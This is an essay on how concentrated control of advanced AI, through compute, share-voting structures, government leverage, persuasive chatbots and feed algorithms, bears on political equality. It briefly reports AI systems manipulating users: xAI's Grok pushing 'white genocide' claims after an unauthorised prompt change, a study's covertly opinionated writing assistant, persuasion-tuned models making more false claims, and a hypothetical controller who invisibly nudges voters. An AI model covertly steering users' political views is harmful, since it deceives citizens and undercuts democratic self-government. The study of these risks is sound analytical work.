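# Does Concentrated Control of Advanced AI Undermine Political Equality?

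## What is political equality, and when does power threaten it?

Political equality means that no citizen has higher standing than others, or more say in how all are governed. Democracies mostly try to secure it through laws that give everyone one vote, the same courts and the same right to run for office. Artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten this ideal because a few companies and governments build and run the most capable systems, while many other people use them to learn, work and deal with officials. An AI system's controller is whoever can decide how it behaves and who may use it. Even where the law treats everyone alike, a controller might have far more say than other citizens, or might settle matters that never come to a vote. Whether that would undermine political equality depends on what political equality means, and people use the phrase in different ways.

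### The vote and the say

The least demanding meaning of political equality is equal formal rights, where the law gives every citizen the same vote and the same entitlements. Equal influence is more demanding, because each person subject to a decision must have as much opportunity as any other for informed, autonomous influence over it. A third meaning, equal standing, concerns how people deal with one another generally, and it fails wherever some have to defer to others as their superiors.

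People can hold the same formal vote as their neighbours and still lack the other two, as many farm workers in Chile did before 1958. Chilean law excluded citizens who could not read from voting, but the *inquilinos*, the permanent workers on the large estates, had the same vote as their landlords if they qualified. They lacked an effectively secret ballot. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2006) models how landlords used jobs to control votes. A landlord cannot watch how hard each worker tries, so he pays a bit more than the worker could earn elsewhere, to make the job worth keeping. He can then threaten to fire the worker for a wrong vote as well as for slack work, and so he gets the vote for less than it would cost to buy on its own. In the model, parties therefore find it cheaper to buy votes from landlords than from independent voters one at a time. In the debate before the reform,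 a Socialist senator told the Conservatives that without the old electoral law the Socialists would hold 18 seats instead of 9.

Baland and Robinson tested whether landlords controlled their workers' votes by comparing Chilean elections before and after the secret ballot was introduced in 1958. Before the change, right-wing parties, which had long been the parties of the landowners, did much better in places where *inquilinos* (tenant workers) made up more of the electorate. Afterward, that difference disappeared. If the workers had simply shared their landlords' politics, it would probably have persisted. The economist David Ricardo had complained in 1824 that in Britain, too, the landlord "really and substantially" had the vote.

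The workers who voted had the same formal right as their landlords, but they lacked influence and standing. A secret ballot does not by itself give them standing, because a worker who votes as he likes may still depend on his landlord's goodwill.

The definition of equal influence refers to opportunity because someone who could vote but stays home is not thereby anyone's inferior. It also requires the influence to be informed and autonomous. *On Democratic Equality* describes two ways social power erodes political equality: dominant groups spend their resources directly in politics, and they also shape the views and preferences of the groups beneath them, for instance through education and culture, which an analysis of only votes and money would miss.

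However, a country could achieve equal influence by giving nobody any. *Having Enough of a Say* raises this objection to strict political equality, which treats no votes for anyone as just as good as one vote for everyone. The article prefers a standard of sufficiency, under which each person should have *enough* of a say, and argues that this can justify "one person, one vote" just as well. The objection seems right at least in showing that how citizens compare with one another cannot be the only thing that matters about how they are governed. The obvious candidate for what else matters is that the people should actually govern themselves.

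### Standing as an equal

Philosophers study equal standing under the name of relational equality, and much of their work starts from Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). Anderson argues against philosophers who took equality to mean compensating people for undeserved bad luck. She asks the reader to imagine the compensation cheques arriving with a letter from a "State Equality Board" explaining that the recipient is, for example, too untalented to command a decent wage or too ugly to find a partner. The cheque may even out the shares perfectly, but the state sends it because it considers the recipient inferior.

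Anderson reads egalitarian movements as mainly fighting social orders that ranked people as superiors and inferiors. She counts two people as equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles the other could accept. In public discussion, this means everyone may take part, others owe them a respectful hearing and a reply, and nobody has to grovel for either. Scheffler (2014), in *The Practice of Equality*, likewise treats equality as an ideal for relationships between people, and holds that justice requires a society whose members relate to one another as equals.

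People can have equal shares and still not relate as equals. In *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay she later wrote for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Anderson points to racially segregated schools, which would have been unequal even with identical funding because the purpose of segregation was to stigmatise. She also mentions a stock hypothetical from discrimination law, in which a boss harasses men and women alike. Harassing everyone equally is no better than harassing only some. Anderson sorts hierarchies by who can give orders to whom, who enjoys esteem, and whose interests count when other people deliberate. The same groups usually rank highest in all three, but not always. Under the old law of coverture, a woman who married into wealth outranked workers in esteem but was powerless against her husband.

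Defenders of equal shares reply that if good relationships matter because they improve people's lives, they can be treated as one more good to distribute fairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) considers this reply seriously but finds it strained. It is odd to distribute amounts of freedom from domination, because it matters that someone dominates as well as that someone is dominated. And two people who dominate each other have equal amounts of this freedom but don't relate as equals. Scheffler also denies that the relational view is merely a variant of the distributive one. Several recent theories combine the two views, which seems sensible because people with very little are easy to dominate.

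The distinction matters in practice for AI. Suppose a company gave every citizen the same excellent AI assistant for free. Everyone would have an equal share, but the company could still withdraw the assistant or change what it recommends, and no user could do anything comparable to the company. An objection to this arrangement would be about power, a term that needs careful definition.

### Power to and power over

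In *Automatic Authorities*, Seth Lazar (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power to* is ability, and AI gives people a good deal more of it. People who cannot draw can now make attractive pictures, and people who cannot afford a professional may get expert help. Lazar thinks the main questions about power to are how to share it fairly and how to keep it from doing harm. *Power over* is a relation in which one party can significantly affect another's interests, options or beliefs.

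In Lazar's example, Alice wants corporate secrets from Bob, who works for a rival firm. If she breaks his arm, she affects his interests directly. If she threatens to break it, she changes his options, because he can no longer keep quiet and stay unharmed. She can also change his beliefs by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. On this account, even honest persuasion is power over somebody, so describing an act as an exercise of power does not in itself condemn it, and a society of equals will be full of people exercising power over one another in small and mutual ways.

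Algorithmic control is the use of automated systems to determine what people may know, have or do. Lazar calls these systems "Automatic Authorities", and his examples include search engines, benefit allocation and social media feeds. He thinks the power belongs to whoever set the rules if a system merely applies them, but that the system itself may hold power if it learns its own rules and runs beyond anyone's effective control.

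Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and dependable its effects on a person are. A lender who can automatically disable a borrower's car after a missed payment has a greater degree of power than one who must rely on slow and unreliable debt collection, even though the debt is the same.

Scope is how much of a person's life the power covers. In Pullman, Illinois, it covered close to everything. A railway-car company built the town in the 1880s, and the economist Richard Ely visited when it had some 8,000 residents. In *Pullman* (1885), he admired the houses and lawns but reported that no private individual owned any land or buildings there, and that even a church had to rent. The residents elected school trustees, yet all but one member of the school board were officers of the company or of another Pullman business. When a senior officer wanted a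 census of the town, he only had to tell a junior officer to take it. An ordinary employer in Chicago might have had as much control over a worker's wages, but none over his street, his library or his landlord.

Power is more concentrated when fewer people hold it and when each of them holds it over more people. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Before such tools, he argues, no individual could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. The head of the company that made COMPAS could influence them by favoring one definition of fairness over another.

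### A very small push on a million voters

Even slight power over each person can be enough to decide what happens to everybody. Lazar gives the example of an evenly split electorate, where someone who can sway each voter by a fraction of a per cent can decide the result.

Suppose 1,000,000 voters choose between candidates A and B, each with an independent 50% chance of choosing A. The expected lead is zero, but chance alone will usually produce a lead for one candidate. The standard deviation of that lead (its typical distance from zero) is about 1,000 votes, because each vote moves the lead by one, and a million independent steps of one typically add up to about the square root of a million.

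Now a controller raises each voter's chance of choosing A from 50% to 50.5%. A can expect 505,000 votes and B 495,000. That lead of 10,000 is ten standard deviations, so B's chance of winning is less than one in a billion billion. On average the push has changed the choice of only one voter in 200, and no voter could detect it from their own experience.

In general, if *N* is the number of voters and *d* is the push on each (here 0.005), the expected lead is 2*Nd* and the standard deviation is about √*N*. Their ratio is 2*d*√*N*, so the same push becomes more decisive as the electorate grows. But this result depends on several assumptions, and changing them one at a time gives quite different answers.

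| Change to the example | Expected lead for A | Standard deviation | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| The electorate is only 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 84% |
| The push reaches one voter in ten | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84% |
| B starts ahead, 51% to 49% | −10,000 | 1,000 | practically 0% |
| A rival pushes equally hard for B | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Voters also swing together, typically by 2 points | 10,000 | 40,000 | 60% |

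The assumption of an even split matters a great deal, because a push of this size shifts the margin by one percentage point and so decides only contests closer than that. Many elections are not that close. Real elections most obviously violate the assumption that voters choose independently, since voters hear the same news and a scandal in the last week moves many of them the same way at once. The final row shows what happens if such events shift everyone's chance of choosing A up or down together, typically by two percentage points, a figure picked only for illustration. The controller then raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. That is far from deciding the result, but it is much more influence than an ordinary citizen has. In the same election, before any push, one person's ballot has roughly a one in 50,000 chance of breaking a tie.

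The arithmetic shows that an effect too small for anyone to notice could be large enough to matter, and that equal votes do not protect against it. Persuasion experiments are needed to establish whether any AI system can move voters by half a point.

### When power needs an answer

Nothing said so far implies that power over others is wrong. Lazar argues that exercising it always raises objections, whatever the purpose. He calls these objections presumptive, meaning that they stand until something answers or outweighs them.

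One account of when power threatens political equality starts from individual freedom. On the simplest view, people are free when nobody interferes with their choices, and AI can threaten that freedom by helping to surveil or imprison them. The republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) instead equates freedom with independence from a master's will. On this view, people lose freedom when they are subject to an agent who can interfere in their choices and whose power they cannot control. Republicans call this condition domination. They object even to kind masters, because domination exists whether or not the agent ever interferes.

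Lazar's objection from social equality is that if A has power over B and B has none over A, their relation is a hierarchy, however well A behaves. Subordination, in the philosopher Niko Kolodny's sense, means ranking below another human being in a social hierarchy. Kolodny treats this inferior rank as grounds for complaint separate from any loss of freedom. Domination and subordination often occur together, as they did on the Chilean estates, but only a human being can subordinate someone, whereas any agent might dominate.

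The remaining objection concerns collective self-determination. Lazar thinks social equality is satisfied if people have an equal opportunity to shape the terms on which they live together, even if they don't use it, whereas self-determination requires that enough of them do use it. This objection therefore applies to a country that gives nobody a vote, because its citizens are not governing themselves even though they may be equal to one another.

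These objections apply very widely. Judges, tax inspectors and head teachers all have power over people, and few egalitarians want to abolish all of these roles. Lazar responds that good results may outweigh the objections but cannot fully resolve them. To resolve them, power has to meet standards for what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. The "what" standard, substantive justification, requires worthwhile ends. The "how" standard, procedural legitimacy, borrows from the rule of law. It requires treating like cases alike, letting people understand and contest decisions about them, and making it possible to remove officials who persistently misuse their position. The "who" standard, proper authority, requires that those who decide have the right to do so. The more an institution pervades people's lives, the more that right should come from the people themselves.

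Technology companies are most likely to find the "who" standard strange, and Lazar illustrates it with a case in which they may well have chosen correctly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps would probably have worked best alongside human contact tracers, but this would have required a central database of people's close contacts. Apple and Google, whose software ran the phones, adopted a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support the human tracers. Lazar leaves open whether the companies weighed privacy against public health properly, but argues that the public health authorities of democracies should have made that judgment. A defender of the companies could answer that firms may design their own products, and that a government wanting a database of everyone's contacts is not a reassuring alternative. The strength of this defence depends largely on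 whether a phone's operating system is still just a product once nearly everyone depends on it. Lazar's principle implies that it is not, which seems the stronger position where no practical substitute exists.

The controller in the million-voter example fares worse. Even if A would govern better, so that the push serves a good end, the voters cannot contest an influence they cannot detect, and none of them authorised it. Lazar gives the "how" and "who" standards the most weight where the stakes are high and where power amounts to governing, that is, setting and enforcing rules for other people. In those cases, he argues, making an AI system safe and beneficial meets only the first of his standards.

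## Who controls advanced AI, and how much political influence does that give them now?

A few American companies build the most capable AI systems. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into an index of general capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 174 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*). A lead this small can disappear with the next release, so concentration is better measured by who has the means to compete for it. Those means include talent and money, but computing power is the easiest to count.

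### Five developers and their chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their share was 63% at the start of 2024, so ownership is getting more concentrated. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch converts every company's AI chips into the number of H100s that could do as many operations per second. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

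A company can control an AI system without owning the chips it runs on, because much of this capacity is for rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much capacity the leading American developers use, and puts OpenAI first, with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025. The estimates are rough because developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch has to infer the number from electricity use and spending.

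These developers do not have most of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably had under half. It warns that the top labs may capture a much larger share within a few years.

The five developers are also not fully independent of one another. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and Amazon, which both own shares in it. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Anthropic also had a contract worth $1.25 billion a month with SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. Rivals can still compete fiercely when one rents its most important input from the other, but each has some power over the other that a count of firms doesn't capture.

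Much of what outsiders know about AI developers comes from the developers themselves. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the seven largest known training runs all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the same data have no figure for the size of their training run, including many of the newest leading ones. Anthropic leads Epoch's index but has none of the seven largest known runs, which could mean that it trains more efficiently or just that outsiders don't know its figures.

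The public ranking also leaves out models that developers have not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so for seven months its staff and a few partners could use a model that hardly anyone else knew about. Leading developers still have stronger models in-house than those they sell, and they give some models only to selected users. It is hard to say how long such a lead lasts. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches people's computers, and attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. Bogaart and colleagues write that this used to require a lot of expertise or special access to frontier models. In Epoch's test, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

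### Who can outvote whom

At most of these companies, a few people can outvote everyone else because they hold special classes of shares that carry extra votes.

| Developer | Computing power used in December 2025, in thousands of H100 equivalents (90% range) | Who holds the deciding votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the company's board |
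| Google DeepMind | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52.7% of the votes in its parent, Alphabet |
| Anthropic | 1,190 (842–1,717) | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% between them, and a trust that elects most directors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 (606–1,638) | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than 61% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 (551–700) | Elon Musk, with 85.1% of SpaceX's votes in May 2026 |

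*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's official filings, describes a June 2026 shareholder vote on a proposal to give every share one vote. The proposal failed, with 3.8 billion votes for and 8.5 billion against. A special class of shares, nearly all held by insiders, carries 8.4 billion votes but makes up only 6.9% of the company's shares. If all those votes went against the proposal, about 96% of the other votes supported it, with only about 0.15 billion against. These figures are estimates because Alphabet doesn't publish results by class.

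The founders' votes made less difference on AI. A proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation won 9% of the vote, and by the same method would have won only about 29% without the insiders' shares. It would therefore still have failed if every share had carried an equal vote. Equal votes would also have given people who use Google's AI no say unless they owned stock.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, no matter how many shares they buy, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the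 votes from their share are divided in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees, who include former US central bank head Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake through the trust's share. The trust may be a weak check on the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

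*Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI, gives Zuckerberg's share of the votes and proposes that all shares carry equal votes within seven years. SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), states that Musk will be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes even after the company sells shares to the public. No founder holds a majority of the votes at OpenAI. The company's reorganisation in October 2025 gave a nonprofit foundation the right to appoint its directors.

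Fifteen people hold the deciding votes at four of the five leading developers: Alphabet's two founders, Anthropic's seven founders and four sitting trustees, Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk. But people who control a company can have less power than their formal votes suggest, at least while the company depends on thousands of skilled employees. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

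### What a government can force on a developer

Governments have powers over developers that no shareholder has. The American government is in the strongest position because, according to Bogaart and colleagues, data centres in the United States have received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10% for those in China. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested how far such powers go.

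Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to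 hostile governments.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found it to be unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law's definition depends on what a company does, so a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive.

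The court's reasoning also implies that a customer with its own copy of a model still depends on the developer, even if that customer is a military. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old version indefinitely.

The designation was still in force in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

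The government did not make Anthropic change its terms. It could refuse to use Claude and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but Anthropic still went ahead with one of the largest share sales ever. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. The threat may matter more to other developers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A smaller company that relied on public contracts might well give in before the dispute became public.

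The department can argue that a company shouldn't be able to refuse, because an elected government, bound by laws that the legislature makes, has a much better claim than seven founders to decide how the military acts. This argument is close to Lazar's standard of proper authority and seems right for most military decisions. Surveillance is a harder case, since some of it may be lawful only because nobody could carry it out on a large scale when the laws were written. Citizens can vote out the government but not Anthropic's founders. In this case, however, the founders' terms protected citizens from the government, though neither side offered citizens a direct say.

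### Money

Campaign spending is the most familiar way for a company to turn wealth into political influence. In the November 2026 midterm elections for the US Congress, cryptocurrency and AI companies spent $250 million through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of this to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

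By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve competitive races in which these groups had spent money, and the side they supported had lost nine. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by the AI groups also lost. Voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

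Donors can also easily inflate their win rates by spreading small sums among safe candidates, which makes them look powerful and may earn them some gratitude. Fairshake, the largest crypto group, advertised that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Nine defeats don't show that the money had no effect. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when voters swung towards the Democrats, and they might have lost by more without the money. But political advertising, which is much of what such money buys, usually has small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, and found that seeing one moved vote choice by less than a percentage point on average.

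Money can also influence Congress without swaying voters. White thinks the crypto groups have much of their leverage in Congress because lawmakers fear them. A representative who expects $10 million of hostile advertising may quietly drop a bill, and a count of election results would miss that. This fear should be weaker after November 2026, particularly because Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the AI groups were changing tactics even before the vote in response to a backlash in both parties.

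Lobbying costs much less. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. The industry's record on legislation is mixed. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, then signed a narrower one a year later. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. That December President Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what the Senate had refused. Federal bills to regulate the most capable models are still pending.

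None of this influence depends on controlling an AI system. The crypto industry bought about twice as much, and a billionaire with no connection to AI could buy it too. The AI industry also funds both sides of the debate over regulation. Backers of the largest AI group, Leading the Future, include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, while Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation. Money from rival controllers partly cancels out, like the two equal pushes in the million-voter example, but people who aren't rich can't buy this kind of influence for either side.

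### Persuasion

The largest experiments so far suggest that a conversation with an AI system can shift people's views by considerably more than the half a point assumed in the million-voter example, if people can be persuaded to have one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues, and then rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% to 52% more, depending on the experiment, than reading a message it had written. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the average shift was about 16 points, and 26 points among people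 who had disagreed to begin with. In one experiment, between a third and a half of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers tested what makes a model persuasive. Larger models were only modestly more persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Further training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. But the same methods made the models less accurate. At the most persuasive settings, about 30% of the claims that could be checked were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

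Opinions on an issue are easier to change than votes for a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans took part. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect researchers had measured for video advertisements in earlier presidential elections. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), the models moved opposition voters by around 10 points. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because voters there already knew more about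 the candidates.

Since then, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has put AI ahead of skilled human persuaders in written conversation as well.

These numbers don't translate directly into election results. A four-point shift on a scale of support does not mean that four in a hundred voters switch sides, since most remain well on their own side of the midpoint. Even if two in a hundred did switch, a campaign would have to hold such a conversation with a quarter of the electorate to raise its vote share by half a point. Researchers paid their participants to talk about politics, but a campaign would find it hard to get a quarter of the electorate to do so, especially people who disagree with it.

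For now, nearly anyone could use AI to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues did not need a developer's permission to make a model persuasive, and they even trained a small downloadable model until it persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o. Because opposing campaigns can both buy persuasion, much of the effect could again cancel out.

A controller already talks to voters, an advantage that these experiments did not test. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's products have around a billion users, and people who come for help with a letter or a tax form do not have to be persuaded to start a conversation. The nearest test is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set to favour one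 answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, as did their opinions in a survey afterwards. The study covered one low-stakes question and measured opinions right away, so it shows that this kind of influence is possible, but not how much it could do in an election.

In one real case, someone inside a company changed what its chatbot told the public. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions and began publishing those instructions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were absurd. Someone who changed only which facts came first, on a subject where people expect disagreement, would be much harder to catch, and no outside campaign could buy that kind of change.

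### Choosing what people see

The clearest evidence of political influence held by those who control AI comes from social media feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) recruited nearly 5,000 American users of X in 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of two feeds for seven weeks. One feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other was X's default feed, in which an algorithm picks and orders posts.

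People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. They were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. They also became more critical of the criminal investigations into Trump and less favourable to Ukraine's president. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists and showed fewer posts from traditional news organisations. Switching feeds did not change which party people said they supported, or how much they disliked the other side.

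Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This helps explain an earlier, apparently reassuring result. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta around the 2020 election, moved tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months and found no significant change in political attitudes. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off cannot detect an effect that persists afterward. But X and Facebook may simply differ, and a study of X in one summer cannot establish what feeds do in general.

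The experiment does not show that X meant to make its users more conservative. An algorithm that picks whatever keeps people reading could have that effect without anyone intending it. But only X can decide what its algorithm favours. An advertiser can buy a place in the feed, and a campaign can write posts that do well in it, but neither can change how the algorithm ranks everybody else's posts. Most users cannot tell what it has left out. X's control of the feed matters more for political equality than the campaign money, even though the measured effects are modest, because other citizens cannot match it by spending more.

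Musk now controls both X's feed and a leading AI developer. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, in which he has a majority of the votes, acquired xAI in February 2026. AI assistants are also taking over some of the work of feeds and search engines, since they select what goes into the news summaries people ask for. The X study compared the feed with and without its algorithm. Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on people who get their news through an assistant for a year.

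### How equal was it before?

Some citizens had more influence than others long before AI. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure this using 1,779 survey questions, from 1981 to 2002, about proposed changes in American policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among middle-income and affluent people, recorded the position of major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

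Support among middle-income Americans seemed to affect policy when Gilens and Page considered it alone. When they put all the groups into the same statistical model, its effect almost vanished, while the effects of affluent people and interest groups remained large. A policy change happened about 18% of the time when only one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. On this evidence, middle-income Americans got what they wanted mostly when richer Americans wanted it too.

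Critics point out that the affluent and the middle class usually agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those, and the middle class on 47%. Bashir (2015) argued that when two groups' opinions are so similar, the original model can make average citizens look powerless even if they are not. These criticisms make it unsafe to conclude that average citizens have no influence. They give less support to the claim that influence is equal, because a small group that wins about half of its disputes with a much larger one still has far more influence per person.

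"Affluent" in Gilens and Page's study means someone at the 90th percentile of income, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. That is far less than Musk or Zuckerberg has, and the surveys included too few billionaires to analyze separately, so the study does not measure how much influence AI's controllers have. It does show that AI's political effects should be compared with those of an already unequal democracy, in which money brought influence. AI companies' campaign spending and lobbying continue that inequality, and control over what a billion people read or hear from an assistant would add to it.

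### Cheap expertise for everyone

AI could also reduce the old inequality. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, and so shifts power towards people who used to lack it. Most voters don't have the time and skill to check a politician's claims against the evidence, or against what the same politician said five years ago, but an AI assistant can do it in a minute. Politicians who expect such checks might also make fewer dubious claims.

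He cites an experiment with around 3,000 people in which those who used AI to look into political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false. The gains were comparable to those from an ordinary internet search, so AI gave people little that they could not already get. The benefit may be greater for work that a search engine cannot do. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project with software called Rosie, which went through the expense claims of members of parliament and published the suspicious ones. Few newspapers have enough reporters to spare for that work.

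Cheap expert advice lets everyone do more, but it does not necessarily make people more equal. Lobbyists can use the same AI assistants, and they have bigger budgets and full-time staff to act on the answers. Still, lobbyists could always hire experts and most citizens could not, so the first bit of good advice probably helps a citizen more. Equal influence also requires people to be informed, and AI could clearly help with that.

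Lionel Page's good scenario requires AI models to serve each user's interests, and competition, transparency and market forces to keep AI companies from having much central influence over what the models say. Competition seems real at present. Anthropic's best model took the lead on Epoch's index from OpenAI's in November, and a suspicious user can put the same question to several assistants. Such competition works well against a bias peculiar to one company, but less well where the companies want the same thing, for example when voters ask their assistants whether AI companies need stricter regulation.

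## Could AI free rulers from needing their citizens' cooperation?

Citizens have power outside elections because governments can do very little without people who work, pay taxes, fight and administer. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the city's trains and cut off its power and water. Kapp gave up after four days.

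Some researchers fear that AI will take this power away. If machines did the work of the clerks, the engine drivers and eventually the soldiers, someone like Kapp could rule without most people's cooperation. Even an elected government that never broke a law would have less to fear from its citizens.

### How being needed protects people

The argument is that rulers depend on very large numbers of people who can refuse to cooperate, which gives rulers a selfish reason to treat them well and respect their political rights. AI that did the same work would remove that reason. The rights might remain in the constitution, but they would be less secure.

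Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how rulers depend on their citizens today. A government that lives on taxes from people's work gains when those people are educated and productive. The need for motivated armies has historically pushed governments to extend political rights. Even a dictator has to staff a security service, and police and soldiers can refuse orders or may turn against a government that badly mistreats the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

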